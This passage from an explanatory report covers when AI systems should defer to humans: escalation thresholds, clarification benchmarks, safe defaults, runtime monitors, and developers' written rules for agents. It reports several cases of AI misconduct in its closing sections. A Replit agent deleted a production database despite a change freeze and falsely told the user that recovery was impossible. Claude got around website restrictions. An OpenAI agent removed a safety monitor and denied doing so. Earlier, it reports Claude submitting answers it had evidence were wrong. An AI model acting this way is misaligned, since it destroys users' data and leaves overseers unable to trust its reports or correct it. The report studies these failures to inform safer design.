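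Routine screening has produced similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, with AI support, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and reading workload fell by 33.5%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gains.

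Instead of triaging scans, AI can replace one of the two radiologists on every scan. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did. The review gives an average effect across this trial, MASAI and a Korean study but advises against using it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

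A software update can also change which cases fall above a triage cut-off. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one AI model on scans from the same Norwegian programme. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. This update was an improvement, but a clinic would have to recheck its records to know that and to see whether the number of scans needing two readers had changed.

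### Limited reviewer time

Transpara's scores divide scans into roughly equal tenths, so a clinic can predict about how many second readings it will need. A threshold based only on costs doesn't make the workload predictable in this way. If an insurer escalates 300 claims a day and its reviewers can handle 150, the backlog grows by 150 claims daily, and after ten days a new claim waits behind ten days' work.

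The break-even formula can include this shortage. When reviewers have time for only 150 claims, each review takes the place of another in the middle group that would have saved 10 in expected errors at a cost of 5. The true cost of a review is therefore 10, its price of 5 plus the lost net saving of 5. The threshold becomes 1 − 10/100 = 90%, which equals the AI's accuracy on the middle group, so the insurer reviews some of those claims and leaves the rest. More staff time would save 5 for each review added per day, up to the 300 claims worth reviewing.

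The number of cases arriving and the number of reviewers available vary from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies this problem in content moderation, where posts that an AI system passes to human reviewers wait in a queue. It proposes a rule for admitting posts to the queue that weighs the expected loss from relying on the AI against the delay that each added post would cause for the others.

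Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best threshold for a queue of length b:

escalate if p < 1 − M(b)/L

M(b) is the review cost plus the expected future cost of adding one more case to the queue. A longer queue raises this cost and lowers the threshold. In the experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25, and each waiting question 0.03 per round. One question arrives each round, and reviewers have a 35% chance of finishing one each round. Without the queue cost, the threshold would be 75%. With it, the threshold never exceeds about 69%, even when no questions are waiting.

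A falling threshold minimises average cost, but it also lets more doubtful answers go out unreviewed at the busiest times. When the queue reaches its limit of eight, the system has to answer every new question itself. This may be acceptable for routine enquiries, but where a single error could be disastrous, the system needs to be able to hold a case until someone can look at it.

#### Learning from reviewed cases alone

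Reviews also provide the data for setting the threshold. An operator usually learns whether a decision was right only if someone checks it, so a system that stops escalating a type of case also stops getting data on it. Suppose the first three answers at some confidence level happen to be right. A system that assumes this 100% success rate will hold will accept every later answer at that level without review, and nothing will correct it if the true rate is 60%.

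Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps its estimate of the system's accuracy deliberately low until it has enough evidence. In a run of 100,000 questions, three right answers out of three give an estimate of only about 1%, so the system keeps escalating. Fifty out of fifty give about 76%, which is enough for it to start answering. The early reviews create extra work for humans, but the researchers prove that the total extra work grows far more slowly than the number of questions.

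They tested the algorithm on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions, with answers from small Qwen models and an answer key in place of human reviewers. They measured confidence as the share of a model's 20 attempts at a question that gave the same answer. On the mathematics questions, agreement tracked accuracy fairly well, and a system that treated it as the chance of being right generally did about as well as the learning algorithm. On the medical questions, agreement was almost uninformative. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. Treating agreement as the chance of being right on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning algorithm.

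## Asking questions when an instruction is unclear

A confidence score estimates the chance that an answer is right for the task as the system understood it, so it can be high even when the system has misunderstood the task. Suppose a customer with three bookings writes "cancel my flight and refund me". The agent may calculate the refund correctly under the fare rules, yet cancel the wrong flight. If it is unsure about a fare rule, it can look it up or pass the case to an expert, but it usually has to ask the customer if it is unsure which flight they mean.

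A model can confidently give a correct answer to the wrong question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, describe a database task in which GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind.

### What can be unclear

Trinh and colleagues sort the gaps in an instruction into three types. Information is *missing* when nobody has supplied a detail the task needs. For example, someone may ask for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. A request is *ambiguous* when it has several reasonable readings, as with a request for "countries in the Middle East", since people draw the region's borders differently. A request is *contradictory* when no answer can satisfy all of it, as when someone asks for statistics on northern California schools but names schools in southern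 California.

Agents seem to notice a missing detail more readily than a vague one. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from workplace and programming tasks. They observed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail may let an agent recognise that something is missing.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ambiguous goals with missing ones on 48 tasks. The researchers ran five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. Agents succeeded in 25.0% of runs when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the researchers estimated the effect of answering them from the same agents' results on fully specified tasks. By that estimate, answers would raise success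 by 6.6 percentage points, to 31.6%, with an ambiguous goal and by 24.1 points, to 36.6%, with a missing one.

Agents rarely asked about unclear restrictions, such as which data they were allowed to open. When the restrictions were missing, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, about the same as with full information, but complied with the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs. The test is severe because an agent has to suspect a rule that nobody has mentioned. The result still matters for legibility because a user who looked only at the finished work would often see nothing wrong.

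### What a question is worth

Asking about every possible doubt would make an agent useless. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard idea from decision theory, which is that a question is worth asking if the answer is expected to improve the decision by more than the question costs. In terms of losses,

value of asking = expected loss if the agent acts now − expected loss after the answer − cost of the question

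In the booking example, suppose the agent estimates a 60% chance that the customer means a July flight to Rome, 30% a July flight to Oslo and 10% a September flight to Paris. Cancelling the wrong flight is a loss of 100, and asking a question is a loss of 5. If the agent acts now, it will cancel the Rome flight, with a 40% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 40.

| Question | Expected loss after the answer | Value of asking |
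|---|---|---|
| Which destination? | 0 | 35 |
| Which month? | 30 | 5 |
| Why are you cancelling? | 40 | −5 |

Asking about the month identifies the Paris flight but leaves the agent guessing between Rome and Oslo. Asking why the customer is cancelling would not help the agent choose a flight, though the answer may be informative in other ways. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also includes a change in the agent's authorization among the effects that can make a question valuable, so asking for permission can be worthwhile even when the request is clear.

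If asking would remove all doubt, the rule is the same as the escalation threshold described earlier. At these costs, the agent should ask unless it is at least 95% sure which flight the customer means.

Typing a reply to an agent's question takes time, and Pu and colleagues list three other drawbacks: the question interrupts the user's other work, waiting for the answer delays the agent, and users trust an agent less if it asks too much.

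To vary the stakes, Dong and colleagues tested their method on a mixture of animal guessing games, with right answers worth 1 point, and medical diagnoses, with right answers worth 10. They also tested it on choosing flights and shopping online. Their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question.

#### When guessing is cheaper

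Sometimes the user can easily correct a wrong guess. If the airline could restore a wrongly cancelled booking at a loss of 8, the expected loss from guessing would be 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, less than the loss from asking a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes such corrections into account. In a test on ambiguous questions, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers.

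An agent that guesses what an unclear instruction means can at least tell the user what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Stating an assumption suits a draft report, because the reader can reject the assumption and request another version. Before an irreversible action, the agent should ask instead.

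Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested their method on simulated cooking tasks, in which each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also did about six points better than an agent that always asked.

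These calculations can be wrong if the agent's list of interpretations is incomplete. An agent that considers only the Rome flight will calculate an expected loss of zero from acting, so it will have no reason to ask. More reasoning does not necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, when left to decide for itself, asked very few questions at reasoning settings above "low". This resembles the earlier finding that reasoning training made models less likely to abstain.

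### HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed HiL-Bench to test whether agents ask about the right things at the right time. Half of its 300 tasks are programming work in real codebases, and half are questions that an agent answers by querying a database. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. Reviewers rejected gaps that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. The team kept a task only if reference models that couldn't ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time.

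Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. For example, an agent may not learn that a school database has seven similar rating columns until it opens the database. On the database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases and 11% when it had no access to them.

The agent can send questions to a simulated human, a language model that has the missing information. If a question asks for a specific piece of that information, the simulated human gives the exact answer. Otherwise, including when the question is too broad, it replies "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, it recognised 91% of relevant questions and wrongly rejected the rest.

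#### How Ask-F1 works

The benchmark scores questions in two ways. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of the gaps it asks about. *Ask-F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either number is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks fifty questions. Four of the questions are relevant, and each covers a different gap. The agent's recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%.

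However, Ask-F1 does not account for the stakes. On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks two questions and fills two gaps scores 67%. An agent that asks twelve questions and fills all four gaps scores 50%, although only this second agent has the information to finish the task. If each question carries a penalty of 5 and a failed task carries a penalty of 100, the second agent's total penalty is 60, while the first agent's is 110 because it fails the task.

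#### Results

The table shows how four models did when they had all the information from the start and when they had to decide what to ask. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks and model | Passed, full information | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
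| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

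The models passed between 67% and 91% of tasks when they had full information, but between 1% and 39% when they had to decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although those tasks had about four gaps each. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, but nearly two thirds were irrelevant.

The pass rates make the models' judgement look worse than the recall figures do, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, and the chances are independent, it will find all four in 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it has a 36% chance of finding all four in at least one of them, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's actual pass rate on database tasks.

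The models did not always ask a question when they noticed a problem. The researchers used another model to classify the failures, including 20 database failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or invented information. In eight of these, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway. GPT-5.4's failures more often began with a false belief. In one task, it relied on a database column despite being told in its instructions that the column did not exist.

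#### Training and newer models

Training can improve these decisions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, separately on 120 database tasks and 120 programming tasks. Each relevant question earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end of a task, the model also earned points equal to the share of the gaps it had asked about. Precision, recall and pass rates all rose on 30 new tasks of each kind. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned more than field-specific habits.

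The rewards encourage asking even when a question is unlikely to be relevant. On a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. A company whose users dislike interruptions would need a larger penalty.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page gave Muse Wonder 1.0 a score of 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 65.3. These appear to be the percentages of all 300 tasks passed in at least one of three attempts. They are not strictly comparable with the published results, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard and 24 in the paper. Even within the leaderboard, the best score is about twice that of Opus 4.6. The large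 gap of early 2026 has narrowed considerably, although the best models still fail about a fifth of the tasks. A pass rate alone does not show whether they ask better questions or just more of them.

### How often Claude Code asks

Evidence from everyday use looks more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex.

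Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to request missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Claude itself classified the reasons and the complexity of the tasks, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

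Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code draws up a plan before it changes anything, may also affect the numbers.

These results are compatible with the low scores on HiL-Bench because Anthropic counted questions, whereas Trinh and colleagues also knew which questions the agent should have asked. Suppose each simple task has one gap, which an agent asks about half the time, and each complex task has four gaps, of which the agent always asks about one. The agent asks twice as often on complex tasks but finds a quarter of the gaps, compared with half on simple tasks.

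In a separate experiment, *CLEAT* (2026) tested several methods on a mixture of clear and unclear instructions. It found that methods that asked questions about the unclear ones at similar rates could differ substantially in how accurately they judged whether a question was necessary.

Users' interruptions also suggest that Claude Code sometimes did not ask a question when it should have. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Some of these interruptions probably dealt with mistakes that no question would have prevented, but others gave Claude Code information it could have asked for.

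The two studies also covered different kinds of work. Every HiL-Bench task has several gaps that block success, while many everyday coding requests may have none. Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, although some of the choices it offered may also have clarified what the user wanted.

How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness. Trinh, Luu and colleagues note in a follow-up that the published HiL-Bench results come from a research harness called SWE-agent, and that products such as Claude Code and Codex have since spread. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. The harness affected the rate more than the model did. Developers therefore have to test the model and harness together, and repeat the test after changing either.

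### Too many questions, and the wrong kind

Some agents ask more questions than they need to. Pu and colleagues gave five models a simulated user who could supply the details missing from their tasks. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that requires agents to use many different tools, the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each rose by 32 percentage points when the models could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

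On programming tasks, however, frequent questions helped. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its pass rate was 22 percentage points higher than when it had no user to ask. Sonnet 4.5, which had done better than GPT-5.2 without a user, asked in only 11% of attempts and did not improve. An operator therefore can't tell whether an agent asks too many questions just by counting them.

Telling an agent how busy the user is changes how much it asks. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. In the busy-executive condition, questions fell from 266 to 124 over 300 attempts. The improvement in the agent's average progress through the tasks fell by only about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points. The agent evidently dropped many of its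 less useful questions, but it also lost some useful information.

Instructing a model to ask when necessary may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing information. Developers' written rules for handling ambiguity may therefore have little effect unless models are trained to apply them.

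A badly designed question can also hand the agent's work back to the user. If the agent asks "How would you like me to handle your bookings?", the user has to work out what it failed to understand, whereas "Do you mean the Rome flight or the Oslo flight?" can be answered in one word. Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in agents' questions was combining several questions in one. This keeps the number of messages down, but the user still has to answer every part.

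Anthropic's categories for why Claude Code stops also do not separate questions that only the user can answer from those the agent could resolve itself. When Claude Code asks the user to choose between approaches, the choice may depend on a preference that only the user knows, or it may be a technical decision that the agent could make better. Similarly, a request for test results is reasonable if only the user can run the test, but otherwise it gives the user a job that the agent could have done.

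Users may also be unable to answer. A shop manager who requests a new checkout page can say which payment methods it should accept, but probably not how the software should handle a failed database connection. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to favour questions that affect the outcome and that users can probably answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate on unclear software tasks while asking fewer questions, an average of 3.0 compared with 5.1. A simulated user gave the answers, so the experiment did not measure how often real people ignore questions or answer them carelessly.

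## Cautious defaults and safe states

Questions and escalated cases do not always get a prompt answer. The user may be asleep, the reviewer may have a full queue, and a self-driving car must brake or keep going before anyone could respond. Designers therefore have to choose a cautious default in advance.

The simplest default is to stop. A system can also take a reversible step, such as archiving a file it was told to delete. It can keep running with reduced function, like the train described earlier that slows down and relies on cameras after its laser sensor fails. Or it can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Each of these defaults is safe only under certain conditions.

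| Default | What makes it safe | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing gets worse while the system is idle | A robot arm loses power and drops its load |
| Reversible step | Someone can undo it fully and notices in time | The archive deletes old files before the owner returns |
| Reduced function | The remaining parts do not depend on the faulty one | Fog blinds the cameras that replaced the laser sensor |
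| Simpler controller | It takes over while recovery is still possible | Braking starts too late to avoid a collision |

### Weighing a mistake against a delay

Consider an agent with instructions to delete old backups from a company's server. It sees a 5% chance that one backup holds the only copy of some customer records, whose loss would cost the company 10,000. The owner will probably reply in ten hours, and keeping the backup costs 1 an hour. The agent can compare its options by their expected losses:

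act now: (1 − p) × L

wait: d × T

take a reversible step: k + (1 − p) × R

Here p is the chance that the action is right and L is the loss if it is wrong. Each hour of delay adds a loss of d, and T is the expected number of hours until a reply. Taking the reversible step adds a loss of k, and undoing it adds a further loss of R.

Deleting the backup has an expected loss of 500, and waiting has a loss of 10. If moving the backup to an archive has a loss of 2, and there is a 5% chance of having to restore it at a further loss of 20, archiving has an expected loss of 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3, so the agent should archive it.

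Waiting can be the more expensive mistake. If the server is full and the company loses 200 an hour because it cannot take orders, waiting ten hours costs 2,000. Without an archive, deletion would have the lower expected loss if the expected wait were longer than two and a half hours.

Reversible steps also depend less on accurate confidence, which is useful because agents' confidence was often a poor guide to their errors in the earlier tests. An agent that wrongly put the risk at 0.05%, a hundredth of its true value, would calculate an expected loss of 5 from deleting the backup and would delete it rather than wait. If it had the option to archive, it would still choose that, because the expected loss would be only about 2.

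The formula leaves out the chance that waiting will bring new information from somewhere other than the expected reply. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that an irreversible choice has an extra drawback when people may learn more later, because it gives up the chance to use what they learn. An average is also a poor basis for deciding whether to risk a death or a leak of medical records. When such losses are possible, an operator can forbid the agent to act without approval, however long the wait.

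### Handing control to a simpler controller

Some systems cannot wait at all, and engineers cannot verify the complex software that runs them. *Runtime assurance* is a way to use such software anyway. The best-known design is *Simplex*, which Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex controller, which performs well, with a simple one that performs less well but is easier to verify. It works as follows:

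1. Engineers establish the *recovery region*, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe.
2. The complex controller runs the system in normal operation and proposes each command.
3. Before a command takes effect, a monitor works out where it could take the system by the time of the next check.
4. If every possible result is inside the recovery region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
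5. The complex controller resumes once the system is back inside the region with some margin, so that control does not switch rapidly back and forth.

For a car whose simple controller only brakes, the recovery region is a matter of distance. The complex controller may continue only if the gap to the nearest obstacle is at least

v × T + ½ × a × T² + (v + a × T)² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed, T the time between checks, a the greatest acceleration the complex controller can command and b the braking the car can rely on. The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is its braking distance after that. At 10 metres per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², the car needs about 11.4 metres.

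The safety argument depends on the monitor, the simple controller, the brakes and the measurement of the gap, but not on the complex controller, which can therefore be a neural network that nobody fully understands. If a sensor overestimates the gap by two metres, the car in this example could hit the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second even though both controllers and the monitor work as designed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, notes that formal guarantees hold only under their stated assumptions and that supposedly redundant parts may share software, calibration or a power supply.

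US Air Force F-16s carry an automatic system to stop pilots from flying into the ground. It continually compares the path of a recovery manoeuvre with a map of the terrain. When the manoeuvre would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Taking over this late keeps false alarms rare, which matters because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering.

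The design is harder to apply to a language-model agent because there is no equation for how much a command could change a company's affairs. A limited version is possible where recovery is well defined. For example, a gate outside the agent could let it change a database only while a recent, tested backup exists. The recovery region is then the set of states that the backup can restore. No backup can recall an email or make a leaked document secret again, so those actions need a different safeguard.

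### The minimal risk condition in automated driving

Carmakers call a car's safe state a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, the engineering society that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 3 car may rely on a person to take over when alerted, but a Level 4 car has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

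UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, specifies what a car does when the driver does not respond to a request to take over. Except in a severe failure, the car gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond. It then turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². Under the original version, the car stayed in its lane, but a later version also allows lane changes.

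Where a car should stop depends on its surroundings. Stopping in a fast lane may cause another crash, so the hard shoulder is usually better. But the car has to keep moving to get there, which is dangerous if its model of the surroundings is wrong.

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how badly this can go wrong. Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, described it in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still hit her, then stopped.

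The software in Cruise's driverless cars could respond to a collision by pulling over or by staying put, depending on the location and apparent severity of the impact and on who else was involved. When one of the cars hit a pedestrian, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her forward. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the car had moved about 20 feet at 7 mph with her underneath, which probably made her injuries worse, according to Anchorage Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged* (2023).

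The car could have stayed in its lane, which was the right response, but it chose to pull over. Pulling over is reasonable after a glancing blow from another vehicle, but only if nobody is under the car or in its way. If staying in the lane has an expected loss of 1 and dragging a person has a loss of 1,000, the car should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. Classifying the collision as a "side impact" is not enough evidence for that. However, staying still would be the wrong default on a railway crossing, so the car needs to know where it is whichever default it uses.

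Predicting this failure would have been hard but possible. The circumstances were so rare that Cruise spent about three weeks after the collision searching its driving records and running simulations. NHTSA lists 950 units of the software, all with the defect. Cruise reported that its update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The failure modes analysis described earlier is meant to make designers consider, before an accident, questions such as what a pull-over would do if the software misidentified the type of collision.

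### Robots that cannot simply stop

Unlike a stopped car, a two-legged robot needs power and constant small corrections to stay upright. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no response is safe for every robot. Stopping at once can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with a person. The paper recommends moving to whatever condition carries the least risk in the task at hand.

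A robot holding a heavy box might reach a safe state by keeping its grip, lowering the box to the floor and only then switching off its motors. A robot helping a patient out of bed may have to finish the movement, because letting go halfway is worse than finishing or never starting.

Machine designers already distinguish between kinds of stop, which the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 groups into three categories. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. A balancing robot generally needs one of the controlled stops, but a saw with a hand near the blade may need the fastest stop.

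Controlled stops need working motors, sensors and software, any of which may have failed. Designers can reduce this dependence with mechanical parts, such as a spring brake that closes when power is lost. Such a brake can hold an arm in place, but it will not keep a walking robot upright. Robots can also run out of safe options, since an early mistake in a long task may become apparent only after the robot touches an object, when recovery is harder. It is therefore better for a robot to check how uncertain it is before lifting a load than while carrying it.

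### Defaults for software agents

Because data is easy to copy, software agents can rehearse or undo many actions, which gives them a practical advantage over robots. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, recommends backing up data before an irreversible step, rehearsing the step first, and recording what the agent did and how to reverse it. It also recommends choosing actions that the agent can reverse itself over ones that the user would have to repair.

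A *preview*, or dry run, shows what an action would change without changing anything. Before an agent deletes inactive accounts, for example, it can list the 340 accounts that match. The owner may notice that the list includes customers who pay once a year. Once the owner approves a list, the agent has to delete exactly the accounts on it, because repeating the search an hour later might return different ones.

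Undo works best when the system delays the irreversible part. A mail program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and a file system can keep deleted files for 30 days. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails. The Model Spec recommends that the assistant offer to archive them instead and show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

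*Limited permissions* restrict what an agent can do, whatever it decides. An agent that only writes reports can have read-only access to the database, so it cannot delete a table even if it misreads its instructions. The 2025 Model Spec applies the same idea to whole tasks by having the user and the agent agree on a scope that covers permitted tools, side effects, costs and when the agent must pause. For a business trip to London, the scope might include flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and up to $4,000, with all bookings made within 24 hours.

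Every such scope also has a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope, so an unsupervised agent can't run indefinitely. But the timer could run out while the agent is halfway through moving a set of records. The Model Spec therefore tells agents that plan irreversible steps to prepare for an abrupt shutdown. The agent could work in small batches and either complete or reverse each one.

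*Confirmation* is the remaining safeguard for irreversible actions, such as publishing a document. It works best if the request comes just before the action and describes it exactly, because "May I proceed?" gives the user nothing to check. The 2025 Model Spec warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may start approving everything automatically. Previews and undo let developers reserve confirmation for the few actions that need it.

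Some products put checks outside the model that does the work. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that follow rules set by the user and go through a separate check before they act. A separate check can catch mistakes the agent misses, but it helps less if it relies on a similar model that misses the same mistakes.

### Two developers' written rules

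OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In the 2025 version, the section on controlling side effects had "root" authority, so neither users nor developers could override it. The new version makes the section a user-level principle, and therefore a default, according to the changelog quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its guidance on side effects.

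The practical effect may be small for people who use an agent directly, because they could already agree to particular side effects as part of a task's scope. It could be larger when a company builds a product for others. In the 2025 version, both developers and users could override user-level defaults, and Mowshowitz found the order of authority basically unchanged. A developer might therefore turn off a precaution that the product's users would have wanted.

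Other parts of the new version are stricter. One root-level rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when the task looks like a test. Mowshowitz also describes a note that models should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. A new section covers human oversight. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should make errors and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying if the recipient's bank details have changed.

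Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives similar advice. It places a very high priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, so the constitution encourages Claude to find a way to ask, make its choices clear and reversible, and continue with other useful work. It advises special caution before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

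Under the constitution, when Claude meets an obstacle such as a failed test or a denied permission, it should be wary of reasoning that a safeguard does not apply. It may report that it cannot do the task as specified. If Claude notices that no human seems to know a process is still running, it can bring the work to an orderly close.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules make an agent more predictable, because a user who has read that it asks about changed bank details knows what to expect. Judgement can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is harder for a user to predict. In practice the two approaches overlap. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining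 faithful to human intent and oversight, and the constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions.

### When agents do not stop

Both documents describe intended behaviour, which agents do not always follow. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

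The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the technical access to break it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, along with a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Separate databases make the accident less likely even if the agent ignores an instruction again. The agent's false report that recovery was impossible was a failure of legibility. A user who believed it would not have tried the undo that was available, so products should show people their recovery options independently of the agent.

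The problem persists in more capable models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In two of the report's four categories, Claude got around a restriction, such as a fee for access to data, when it could have stopped and reported the obstacle. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

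The constitution recommends that an agent, by default, not work around restrictions when it meets an obstacle. An obstacle can mean that a tool is broken or that somebody does not want the agent to go further, and an agent trained to finish tasks has a reason to assume that the tool is broken.

OpenAI also accepts that its production models do not fully follow its Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the new version, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. These accounts show that written defaults can fail, but none compares the failures with the number of times agents met a similar restriction and stopped, so they give operators no failure rate to use in planning.

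### Theory of agents that ask before irreversible mistakes

Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error, which is unacceptable if an error could be fatal. Theorists have studied whether an agent can instead learn by asking a *mentor*, a person or system whose behaviour is known to be safe.

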